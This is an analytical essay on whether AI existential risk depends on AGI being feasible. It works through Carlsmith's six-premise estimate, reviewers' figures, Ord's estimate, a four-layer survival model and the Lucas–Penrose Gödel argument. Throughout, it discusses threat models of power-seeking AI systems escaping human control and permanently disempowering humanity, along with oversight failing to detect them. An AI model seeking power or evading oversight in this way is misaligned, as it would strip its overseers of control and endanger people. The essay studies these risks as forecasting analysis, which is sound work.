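# Is the existential risk from AGI conditional on its being built? Feasibility skepticism and the case for AI risk

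## What it means for the risk to depend on AGI being built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds humans at most or all cognitive tasks. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some researchers fear that AGI would cause such a catastrophe, mainly because people might lose control of machines more capable than they are. Others doubt that anyone will build AGI, at least for a very long time, and some of them conclude that the fear is unfounded.

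Both camps agree that AGI cannot harm anyone unless it is built. Every estimate of the chance that AGI destroys humanity therefore includes an estimate, often unstated, of the chance that AGI is built. People usually give their P(doom), or "probability of doom", as a single percentage, without saying whether they assumed that AGI will be built. Suppose two people both answer 10%, but one assumed that AGI will be built, while the other gave it a 50% chance and included that in the answer. If both ignore catastrophes that do not involve AGI, the second person puts the risk from AGI, if it is built, at 20%, twice the first person's figure.

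### Four meanings of "feasible"

Someone who calls AGI infeasible may be denying any of four claims:

- AGI is possible in principle: no law of logic, mathematics or physics rules it out.
- AGI is feasible in practice: people could build it by a stated date, at a cost someone would pay.
- Someone will in fact build AGI by that date.
- A particular method, such as machine learning, will produce AGI by that date.

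Each claim entails the ones above it, so doubting one claim means doubting those below it, but not those above it. A proof that physics forbids AGI would refute all four. If one method failed, that would refute only the claim about that method, as long as another route remained open.

The distinction between what machines could do in principle and what they will do in practice is as old as the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He asked "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well", not whether the computers then available would. He separately predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes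 of questions. A reader could accept that such computers are imaginable and still reject this forecast.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gives the clearest account of the gap between what people could build and what they will build. He argued that human-level AI will arrive "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from exercising their capacity to create other intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war might set technology back enormously, or people might decide that they do not want such machines and stop the research. In each case AGI is feasible but nobody builds it. Chalmers admitted that the line between lacking a capacity and being prevented from using it is blurry, since a shortage of resources could count as either.

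He also listed four possible methods: brain emulation (simulating a brain neuron by neuron), artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning. He doubted that direct programming would succeed but ruled out none of the others. In 2010 he thought that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms, and he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Yet he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhere over one-half, which is consistent with his low confidence in the methods of the day.

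### The risk as a sum

Let B stand for the event that someone builds AGI within the period under discussion, and C for the event that AI causes an existential catastrophe in that period. Either B happens or it does not, so the probability of C is the sum of two parts. This is the law of total probability:

P(C) = P(B) × P(C|B) + P(not B) × P(C|not B)

The vertical bar means "given". The pieces are as follows:

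- P(C) is the overall risk, with the chance that AGI never arrives already counted in.
- P(B) is the probability that someone builds AGI.
- P(C|B) is the conditional risk: the probability of catastrophe given that someone builds AGI.
- P(not B) is the probability that nobody does, which equals 1 − P(B).
- P(C|not B) is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe even though nobody builds AGI, for instance because weaker systems help people make weapons.

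The formula is a theorem and holds for any two events. All the disagreement concerns the numbers that go into it. Take a conditional risk of 0.2 and a risk without AGI of 0.01, both chosen purely for illustration, and let P(B) vary:

| P(B) | Part of the risk that comes with AGI | Part that comes without AGI | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.5% | 10.5% |
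| 0.05 | 1% | 0.95% | 1.95% |
| 0 | 0% | 1% | 1% |

Cutting the chance of AGI from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the overall risk from 10.5% to 1.95%. This reduction is large but smaller than the tenfold cut in P(B), because the part of the risk that comes without AGI nearly doubles as a future without AGI becomes more likely. At P(B) = 0.05, that part is about half of the total. With these numbers, the overall risk equals 0.01 + 0.19 × P(B), so it cannot fall below 1%, however unlikely AGI is.

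The conditional risk stayed at 0.2 down the whole table, although the usual definition of conditional probability doesn't apply in the bottom row, where P(B) is 0 and it would require dividing by zero. Someone who lowers P(B) from 0.5 to 0.05 now thinks AGI is less likely to be built, which implies nothing about what it would do if it were.

This is why two kinds of skeptic need separate names. A feasibility skeptic doubts that anyone can build AGI, or can build it within the period discussed. A danger skeptic accepts that AGI may be built but doubts that it would cause an existential catastrophe. The two can reach the same overall estimate. With P(B) = 0.05 and a conditional risk of 0.2, the feasibility skeptic gets 1.95%. A danger skeptic who gives AGI an even chance of being built and a conditional risk of 0.029 also gets 1.95%. If a laboratory then builds AGI and both accept that it has,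 the feasibility skeptic's estimate rises to 20% and the danger skeptic's to 2.9%. They would presumably also want different preparations beforehand, and a survey that recorded only their overall estimates would not show this difference.

The separation is not perfect in practice, because the same reason for doubt can affect both probabilities. A person who thinks AGI needs many decades of new science may also expect researchers to use those decades to learn how to control it, and so may lower P(C|B). This probability is also an average over the ways people might build AGI, weighted by how likely each is, so ruling out one method shifts the weights. That can change the average, because an emulated human brain might behave quite differently from a system that emerged from artificial evolution. In both cases, though, lowering P(C|B) requires a separate argument that researchers will use the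 time well or that the remaining methods are safer.

How capable a system must be to count as AGI also matters. Chalmers used three thresholds: AI, at least as intelligent as an average human; AI+, more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and AI++, or superintelligence, as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A lower threshold makes B more likely and, other things equal, makes P(C|B) lower. Combining P(B) from an author who uses a low threshold with P(C|B) from one who uses a high threshold will therefore overstate the risk.

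### The condition in early writing

The first writers on dangerous machines mostly described the danger as conditional on our building them. Some also estimated how likely we were to build them, and they generally kept that estimate separate from the claim about danger.

One objection Turing answered in 1950, which he called "Heads in the Sand", was that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they cannot think. He considered it too insubstantial to need refuting and suggested that consolation would be more appropriate. He thought it came from the wish to see humanity as necessarily superior, so that it could never lose its "commanding position". In terms of the formula, the objector infers a low P(B) from a frightening P(C|B). This inference fails because the badness of an outcome is no evidence that a machine cannot be made to work.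 Dread can lower P(B) if it leads people not to build the machine, but that is a prediction about human conduct, of the kind Chalmers later classed as disinclination and active prevention, and it does not support the belief that machines cannot think.

A year later, in the BBC radio talk *Can digital computers think?*, Turing (1951) said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, for example by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would feel "greatly humbled" as a species. He compared this prospect with that of the pig or the rat overtaking humanity. Hardly anyone would deny that this is possible in theory, he said, but nobody loses sleep over it, since it would take several million years. He thought the danger from intelligent machines was much nearer and would almost certainly arrive within a thousand years, "if it comes at all". The comparison shows why possibility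 in principle settles so little, since Turing accepted it for both pigs and machines and distinguished them by how soon the danger might arrive. He also left open whether the danger from machines would arrive at all.

Another of his talks from 1951, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, states the conditional most clearly. He asked his audience to assume, for the sake of argument, that intelligent machines were possible, and to consider the consequences of building them. He argued that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so at some stage people should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Such a loss of control need not mean extinction, and whether it would be an existential catastrophe would depend on what the machines did next.

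The statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once people have designed a good enough machine, they can have it design a better one, and an "explosion" follows. He thought the result could be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. On this view, the risk depends on what the machines aim at as well as on whether they are built.

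Good's best-known statement came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design still better ones, and people would never have to invent anything again, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That proviso concerns P(C|B). Good also addressed P(B), writing that it was more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. The failed forecast is a reason to distrust confident dates, but it has no bearing on whether the machine would have been docile. Chalmers drew the same lesson about dates from the whole history of AI, writing that the failure of forecasts which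 had looked reasonable at the time should make people revise their prior beliefs significantly.

The same paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine," which fits poorly with Good's later use as a prophet of doom. He thought a future without the machine was dangerous too. The formula above leaves out this danger because C covers only catastrophes that AI causes. A low P(B) would not reassure a feasibility skeptic who shared Good's worry.

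Chalmers's 2010 argument turns Good's reasoning into three premises, each qualified by "absent defeaters": there will be human-level AI before long (within centuries); if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (within decades); and if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after that. He gave two main arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine and people will eventually be able to emulate it. The other is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Both arguments start from what is possible in principle, but each needs a further step to reach what people will be able to do, and a feasibility skeptic can object to that step. Chalmers allowed that human-level AI may be impossible if nonphysical processes help to drive the brain and no one can reproduce them.

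The step to AI+ assumes that people will probably create AI by a method they can then improve, as they improve almost every program. The step to AI++ assumes what he called a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considered this thesis the most promising one to dispute. A 10% gain in one generation might yield only 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after, with the gains shrinking too quickly to produce an intelligence explosion. A critic who argues this can expect AGI and still doubt superintelligence. That critic is a danger skeptic, with a lower P(C|B), if B means AGI, but a feasibility skeptic if B means superintelligence.

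The three premises concern whether superintelligence will exist, not whether it will cause harm, and the qualifier "absent defeaters" limits only the claim about existence. Chalmers discusses the danger separately, in another conditional. He wrote that if there is a singularity, meaning an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, the potential dangers include an end to the human race, and the potential benefits are also enormous. He added that even a small chance of a singularity would make it worth thinking about how to influence the outcome. This assumes that a small P(B) is still too large to ignore, which many feasibility skeptics would dispute.

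### Does doubt about feasibility remove the risk?

Four answers are in circulation:

- Yes, because nobody can ever build AGI, so P(B) is zero and its dangers are imaginary.
- Yes for now, because nobody knows how to build AGI, and P(B) is negligible over any period worth planning for.
- Only if people act on it, because building AGI is a choice and P(B) depends on what companies and governments decide.
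- Not entirely, because AI could cause an existential catastrophe without ever reaching AGI.

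## How existential-risk researchers include feasibility in their estimates

In the best-known estimates of existential risk from AI, researchers treat the feasibility of AGI as one uncertain premise among several. They accept that AGI may prove too hard or too expensive to build, so they estimate the probability that it is feasible and multiply this by the probabilities of the other premises. On most of their numbers, the remaining risk is still large, but its size depends mainly on those other premises.

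### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed estimate of this kind. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated the probability that people will lose control of power-seeking AI systems, causing an existential catastrophe by 2070.

His argument is about what he calls APS systems, which have three properties:

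- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models are good enough to represent what gaining and keeping power over people would achieve.

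AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, can plan, but Carlsmith does not count it as strategically aware because its models cover only the game board.

He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true, which is what allows him to multiply them:

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
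| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This scales up until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
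| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%.

The requirements for an APS system are weaker than those for AGI. Carlsmith wrote that a system can meet them without being "human-level", and that he deliberately included weaker systems, some of which might not be very threatening. So someone who doubts that machines will ever match people at most cognitive tasks could still accept his first premise, if they expect machines to beat the best humans at a few powerful tasks and to plan strategically. Including weaker systems also tends to lower the probabilities of the later premises.

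Carlsmith defended the 65% only briefly. He pointed to a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which extrapolates trends in machine learning and gave a probability above 65% for "transformative AI" by 2070, and to the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median forecast in April 2021 put the first publicly known AGI in 2038. He also cited a 2017 survey of AI experts. Their median probability that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066 was above 30% or above 50%, depending on the wording of the question. For the full automation of labor by the same year, the medians were 3% or 10%. Carlsmith noted the inconsistency and gave the exact figures little weight. He could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but thought that less than about 10% would be "weirdly confident".

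This is weak support for a probability that multiplies all the later ones. The survey alone is compatible with anything from 3% to more than 50%. But fully automating labor is much harder than building an APS system, so the low answers do not directly imply a low probability for the first premise. Carlsmith invited readers to substitute their own forecasts.

### Why feasibility and incentives are separate premises

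The first premise is that building an APS system would be possible and affordable, and the second is that someone would have a strong reason to build one. The first can be true even if the second is false. Carlsmith observed that many valuable tasks, such as translating languages or classifying proteins, do not seem to need planning or strategic awareness. Specialized systems may do these tasks better, and developers may avoid building strategic planners because such systems are risky. He gave a 20% chance to roughly this kind of future, in which APS systems are feasible but modular or non-planning AI does nearly all the work.

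Carlsmith gave three reasons for his 80% estimate that, if systems with planning and strategic awareness are feasible, there will be strong incentives to build them. These abilities look useful for many jobs, the most efficient way to build a capable system may happen to produce them, and they may emerge as by-products of sophistication whether or not anyone wants them. He defined "incentive" broadly enough to cover the unwanted cases. For example, if people will buy tables and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, there is an incentive to make flammable tables.

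Keeping the premises separate distinguishes someone who expects the research to fail from someone who expects it to succeed but thinks buyers will want something else. A laboratory demonstration of an APS system would refute the first view but not the second. If the only premise were "someone will build APS systems", both people would assign it the same low probability, and nobody could tell what evidence should change it.

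Multiplying the probabilities of these two premises gives 52%, the chance that APS systems are both feasible and in demand. This only approximates P(B), the probability that someone builds the system. Carlsmith pointed out that people might build APS systems without strong incentives, for example out of scientific curiosity. But a worldwide ban could also stop everyone despite strong demand. None of his six premises deals separately with a ban, so a reader who expects one has to lower the figure for incentives or for deployment.

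### Changing only the first premise

Premises 2 to 6 multiply to 0.079, which makes 7.9% Carlsmith's implied conditional risk, given that APS systems are feasible by 2070. If the other five numbers stay where he put them, his overall estimate is 7.9% times whatever probability a reader gives the first premise:

| Probability that APS systems are feasible by 2070 | Overall risk by 2070 |
| --- | --- |
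| 100% | 7.9% |
| 65% (Carlsmith) | 5.1% |
| 30% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 0.4% |

Raising the probability of feasibility from 65% to 100% adds less than three percentage points to the risk estimate. Lowering it can reduce the estimate by any factor. A skeptic who puts feasibility at 5% would get an estimate 13 times smaller, and one who puts it at 0.1% would get less than one in ten thousand. The recent progress that has made many people more confident about feasibility therefore raises this estimate only modestly, unless it also changes their view of the later premises.

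Feasibility alone is unlikely to explain why Carlsmith's estimate rose above 10% in 2022. His note gives only the new total, but with the other premises fixed at their 2021 values, raising feasibility to 100% brings the product to only 7.9%. He had probably become more pessimistic about at least one later premise.

The bottom rows approach zero only because the product leaves out some risks. Carlsmith called it a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. He said he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also left out risks that do not involve power-seeking, such as AI that puts too much power in the wrong human hands. These belong mostly to the second term of the formula in the previous section, and doubts about APS systems do not remove them.

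He was also very uncertain about his own estimate. Using low and high values for all the premises gave him a range from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

### How far the reviewers differed

Open Philanthropy invited people to review the report and give their own estimates. A form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked for rough probabilities on claims it described as imprecise, on the view that a rough number is better than a word like "plausible". Twelve reviewers gave answers for the first premise. Eleven of the answers ranged from 10% to 90%. The twelfth, from an anonymous reviewer, was ambiguous but seems to mean more than 99%.

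The lowest figure came from the philosopher David Wallace, who expected APS systems to take longer than Carlsmith did. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner was also well below Carlsmith. The philosophers David Thorstad and Ben Levinstein were above him, as were a second anonymous reviewer and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Dividing each person's overall estimate by their figure for the first premise gives a rough conditional risk:

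| Reviewer | APS systems feasible by 2070 | Overall risk by 2070 | Implied conditional risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wallace | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 5% | 8% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 12% | 16% |
| Soares | 85% | over 77% | over 90% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 2% | 2% |

The division is approximate because it assumes that all of the risk depends on the first premise being true, and because reviewers did not have to calculate their total risk from the probabilities they gave the premises.

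Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both put the overall risk at 2%, but for opposite reasons, like the feasibility skeptic and the danger skeptic in the earlier example. Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely by 2070 but quite dangerous if they came, while the reviewer thought they were almost certain to be feasible but unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad and Levinstein gave the same probability that APS systems would be feasible, yet Levinstein's estimate of the overall risk was 600,000 times Thorstad's.

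Across the whole group, the estimates for feasibility differ by a factor of about ten and the overall estimates by a factor of nearly four million, so doubt about feasibility explains very little of the disagreement among these people. But they were a selected group, all willing to review a long report on AI risk, and none seems to have thought APS systems impossible. Superforecasters, who were selected differently and have accurate records on short-term questions about world events, later gave probabilities for the same premises.

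### Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next hundred years at one in ten, the largest part of his total of one in six for all causes. He started from what he took to be the overall view of AI experts, that there is about a one in two chance that AI agents able to outperform humans at almost every task will be developed within the century. If all of the AI risk comes from such agents, these estimates imply a risk of about one in five conditional on their being developed.

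Ord therefore gives the technology a lower probability than Carlsmith does but estimates a higher overall risk. His conditional risk is more than twice as high, partly because his threshold is higher, requiring systems that can do almost every task rather than just a few powerful ones. His estimate also covers a period twice as long, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's request that readers not take his figures as precise, since their purpose was "to show the right order of magnitude". By that standard, moderate doubt about feasibility makes little difference. A reader who lowers his estimate of the chance that AGI is built from one in two to one in four gets an overall risk of 5% instead of 10%, a difference that Ord's caveat allows for. A skeptic who changes only that probability has to lower it to about 5%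 to reduce the overall risk by an order of magnitude, to 1%.

Taking the one-in-two chance of AGI from experts avoids relying on one philosopher's forecast of technology. But the 2017 survey that Carlsmith cited suggests that experts' estimates depend on how the question is framed. They gave much lower probabilities when asked about automating jobs than when asked a question closer to Ord's threshold for AGI.

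### Four layers of safety

Carlsmith and Ord ask what has to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round and ask what would save us. These three philosophers begin with a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and each premise can fail in two main ways:

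- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make it extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals do not lead it to destroy us.
- Oversight: extremely powerful AI exists and some of it has the goal of destroying us, but we reliably detect and disable it.

They compare these to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and disaster gets through only where the holes line up. The probability of destruction is the chance that the first layer fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on through all four. If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

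They tried out the model on five imaginary people. In the table below, the second column has each person's chance that each layer works, in the order above, and the third has the published result. The last three columns change the technical-plateau figure alone:

| Person | Chance each layer works | Destruction | Plateau at 0% | Plateau at 90% | Plateau at 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
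| Strong optimist | 90, 90, 90, 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Moderate optimist | 50, 50, 50, 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% | 1.25% | 0.13% |
| Alignment fan | 10, 20, 50, 40% | 21.6% | 24% | 2.4% | 0.24% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5, 30, 20, 10% | 47.9% | 50.4% | 5.0% | 0.50% |
| Pessimist | 10, 10, 10, 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% | 7.3% | 0.73% |

The asymmetry in Carlsmith's numbers appears here too. The pessimist already thought a technical plateau unlikely, so ruling one out raises the pessimist's risk estimate by only seven points. But if the chance of a plateau is set at 90%, the estimate falls from 65.6% to 7.3%, still slightly above the moderate optimist's original figure.

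The pessimist's published estimate is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. If both held the same view of the technical plateau, whatever that view was, the ratio would still be 729. As with Carlsmith's reviewers, most of the difference comes from beliefs about a world in which the technology works.

For Cappelen and colleagues, a technical plateau must keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity by any route, including misuse by terrorists. To justify giving the plateau a high probability, someone who believes that machines will never match the full range of human abilities must also believe that nothing short of AGI could destroy humanity.

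The model covers a few thousand years, which makes a high number in this row even harder to justify. The paper mentions familiar reasons to expect progress to stall, such as that larger language models may never learn to plan or that developers may run out of human-written text to train on, but argues that these obstacles matter more for the next few decades than for the next few millennia. Arithmetic supports this. If researchers have a 1% chance per decade of overcoming a barrier, it has a 95% chance of lasting fifty years but only a 5% chance of lasting three thousand. A skeptic would therefore need a barrier that effort does not wear down, such as a law of physics, rather than a shortage of ideas or data.

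This is evidence against a permanent plateau, but the skeptic may never have claimed one. Many people who say AGI is infeasible mean that it will not arrive in their lifetime, or soon enough to plan for, and an estimate over thousands of years does not address that claim. The long horizon also raises the risk elsewhere in the model, because a small yearly chance that oversight fails adds up too. The moderate optimist's 6.25% therefore does not confirm Carlsmith's 5% by 2070. The two estimates also count different outcomes. Cappelen and colleagues do not count a future in which AI holds political control but leaves people considerable personal freedom, while under Carlsmith's sixth premise that future would probably be a catastrophe if nobody chose it and nobody could reverse it.

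Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5% and that ruling it out requires unreasonable confidence in the layers. They argue at length that each layer is weak, including the cultural plateau, because rival developers all have reasons to keep going. But they chose the percentages in their table for illustration, so the table can be used to work out what a given set of beliefs implies, but not as evidence for those beliefs.

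### Whether long chains bias the estimate

Carlsmith and Cappelen and colleagues both reach their totals by multiplying several probabilities, and critics have argued that this habit gives answers that are too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named it the multiple stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman, writing as jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quoted Yudkowsky's account, which has three parts:

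- People fail to condition properly. When they judge the fifth stage, they should imagine a world in which the first four have already happened and revise their whole picture accordingly, and they rarely revise it enough.
- People forget that there may be other routes to the same result, so that some listed stages are not really required.
- People prefer middling probabilities. With enough stages, anyone can make anything look unlikely.

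Yudkowsky's main example was the election forecaster Nate Silver, who had listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination might collapse. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had estimated Trump's chances in the late stages from his original view of Trump, even though a Trump who had got through all the early stages would be a much stronger candidate than Silver had first thought.

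As an example of the third problem, a reader who never gives a premise a probability above 80% can give a six-premise argument at most 26% and a ten-premise argument at most 11%, however good the argument is.

Yudkowsky had also criticized Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman agreed that all three mistakes are possible, but replied that he had made his probabilities conditional, saw only one serious route to revival, and had wanted the answer to come out high. He added that businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at each step, and that this works much better than guessing the final rate directly. His point about the method is fair, but a business can check its rates against thousands of past customers, and nobody can do that for the premises about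 AI.

Soares made the charge against Carlsmith in particular. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agreed that the risk by 2070 is at least 5% but called that number "much too low". He argued, among other objections, that the chain should list the steps needed for survival, because survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. Six steps with an 80% chance each make the chance of catastrophe 26% if catastrophe requires all six, but 74% if survival does. A person could find either list reasonable, so the bias can run in both directions, depending on which outcome the author breaks into steps.

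Some reviewers of Carlsmith's report did not trust the estimates they got by multiplying their own probabilities for his premises. Daniel Kokotajlo, who shared the worry that splitting an argument into multiple stages can make the final estimate too low, gave the premises probabilities that multiply to about 44% but put the overall risk at 65%.

Carlsmith had already acknowledged all three problems, but replied that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to be true. He also recast the argument with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The match is only weakly reassuring, because he had set out to keep his numbers consistent across the versions and said he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. A better test would be to give the three-premise version to people who had never seen the six-premise one.

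The objection is much weaker against the feasibility premise than against the others. That premise comes first, so estimating its probability doesn't require imagining that earlier stages have happened. It also doesn't depend on a particular route, since any APS system would satisfy it, whether a brain emulation or a trained neural network. A preference for middling probabilities might still have pulled the estimate toward 65%, but it could as easily have lowered a figure that should have been 95% as raised one that should have been 20%. The other two problems arise in premises 2 to 6, which together make up the conditional risk.

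Correcting those premises could raise the estimate considerably. If their probabilities were moderately higher, say 90%, 60%, 80%, 60% and 98%, the conditional risk would rise from 7.9% to about 25%, and the overall risk from 5% to about 17%. A skeptic who gives feasibility a 5% probability would then put the overall risk at 1.3%. So if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the bias, the skeptic's discount still applies, but to a higher conditional risk.

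### When the premises are unconditional

Thorstad, the reviewer with the very low estimate, later restated Carlsmith's argument in a way that makes doubts about feasibility harder to handle. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) labels each premise, starting with Possibility and Incentives, and treats them as unconditional claims. Carlsmith gave his third premise a probability on the assumption that APS systems are feasible and in demand. In Thorstad's version, the premise is simply that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive.

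This structure works well for laying out objections. If all six statements are true, catastrophe follows, so a critic needs to refute only one. Thorstad noted that critics could attack Possibility on technological grounds or Incentives on financial and political ones, but his paper challenges a later step. Some mathematical results supposedly show that AI agents will tend to seek power. He argued that they fall well short of showing that agents would want power badly enough to disempower humanity permanently. He is a danger skeptic who also thinks feasibility is open to challenge, which fits his review, where he gave feasibility 75% and the third premise 0.1%.

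However, multiplying the premises' probabilities gives the wrong answer if the premises are stated unconditionally. Suppose a feasibility skeptic gives APS systems a 5% chance of being feasible by 2070, and a 20% chance of seeking power disastrously if they are. The chance of disaster is 5% times 20%, or 1%. The unconditional claim "APS systems will seek power disastrously" already has a probability of 1%, because it can be true only if the systems exist. Multiplying by 5% again gives 0.05%, a twentieth of the correct figure, because it counts the doubt about feasibility twice. With six premises, a careless reader could count that doubt five or six times.

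Thorstad did no such multiplication, but the mistake is easy to make in ordinary argument. Someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy may dismiss the claim that it would seek power for the same reason. Conditional premises prevent this because the skeptic has to assume, when answering the later questions, that AGI works.

### Timing and danger

In the tables above, only the feasibility figure changes. The arithmetic is valid, but the resulting forecasts are doubtful because the danger also depends on when AGI arrives. The sooner it comes, the less time researchers have to make it safe and governments have to prepare. Carlsmith's 65% is spread over possible dates between 2021 and 2070. He touched on the connection when he discussed the difficulty of controlling what AI systems aim at, remarking that fifty years is a long time to make progress.

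To see the effect, split his 65% into a 30% chance that APS systems become feasible before 2045 and a 35% chance that they do so between 2045 and 2070. Let the conditional risk be 12% for the early arrivals and 4.4% for the late ones. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce his overall 5.1%. Now compare him with two people who disagree only about the early period:

| | Feasible before 2045 | Feasible 2045–2070 | Overall risk | Overall risk with the conditional risk held at 7.9% |
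| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near-term skeptic | 5% | 35% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Carlsmith's total | 30% | 35% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Near-term believer | 65% | 35% | 9.3% | 7.9% |

Doubting that AGI is near lowers the risk estimate by more than the simple calculation suggests, because it gives less weight to the scenarios where AGI arrives early, which are the most dangerous. Expecting AGI soon gives those scenarios more weight, so it also raises the estimate by more than the calculation suggests. The earlier conclusion that certainty about feasibility adds little to the estimate holds if the new confidence is spread evenly over the possible arrival dates, but confidence that AGI will come early adds more.

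A fixed deadline produces a similar pattern. If APS systems become feasible in 2069, they have only a year to cause a catastrophe before the estimate's 2070 deadline. Later arrival therefore looks safer partly because the estimate leaves out any harm after that date. Carlsmith said that a later deadline would raise his numbers. If a skeptic expects AGI in 2090 instead of 2060, his estimate for 2070 would exclude the risk, but AGI could still cause a catastrophe this century.

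Wallace suggested a different link, which depends less on time than on what people have to learn. He suspected that understanding the goals of AI systems is closely tied to understanding how to build APS systems. If so, the scientific advances still needed to build APS systems, which make him doubt that they will be feasible by 2070, would also make these systems easier to control. He gave the third premise 30%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%. The anonymous reviewer at 90% raised a similar possibility, that making AI systems more capable may require better control over how they make decisions.

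Delay does not guarantee safety on either account. Safety research might make little progress until there are advanced systems to study, so decades of waiting would reduce the risk less than the table assumes. More companies and countries might also be able to build dangerous systems by then, and Carlsmith listed the number of such actors among the factors that make reckless deployment more likely. A skeptic who revises the feasibility figure should therefore re-estimate the later premises for the dates still possible, and may find that the conditional risk has gone up.

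## The view that AGI cannot be built

Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed widely about how likely AGI is to be feasible, but none of them seems to have put the probability at zero. Other writers put it at or near zero. If they are right, the part of the risk that depends on AGI is also close to zero.

An argument that AGI cannot be built shows there is no existential risk from it only if the argument rules out every machine able to overpower humanity. Some arguments might rule out only machines with minds like ours, or only machines that learn from data to behave like us. The risk would then remain, since a machine might overpower humanity without resembling a human.

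### Gödel's theorem

The oldest argument comes from mathematical logic. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, there is a sentence G that is true exactly when F does not prove it. Because F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

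The philosopher J. R. Lucas applied Gödel's incompleteness theorem to machines in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). A computer that proves theorems follows fixed rules, so its output corresponds to some formal system. Lucas and Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that this system's Gödel sentence is true, although the computer cannot prove it. Since the same argument applies to every computer, they concluded that no computer can match the human mind.

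The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the best reply. The mathematician can prove only that G is true if F is consistent, and the computer can prove that too. To assert G outright, the mathematician must know that F is consistent, and nobody could easily know this about a system complicated enough to match a human mind. People also make mistakes and hold contradictory beliefs, and Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems. Turing had given a related answer in 1950, pointing out that nobody had proved the human intellect free of the limits that apply to machines.

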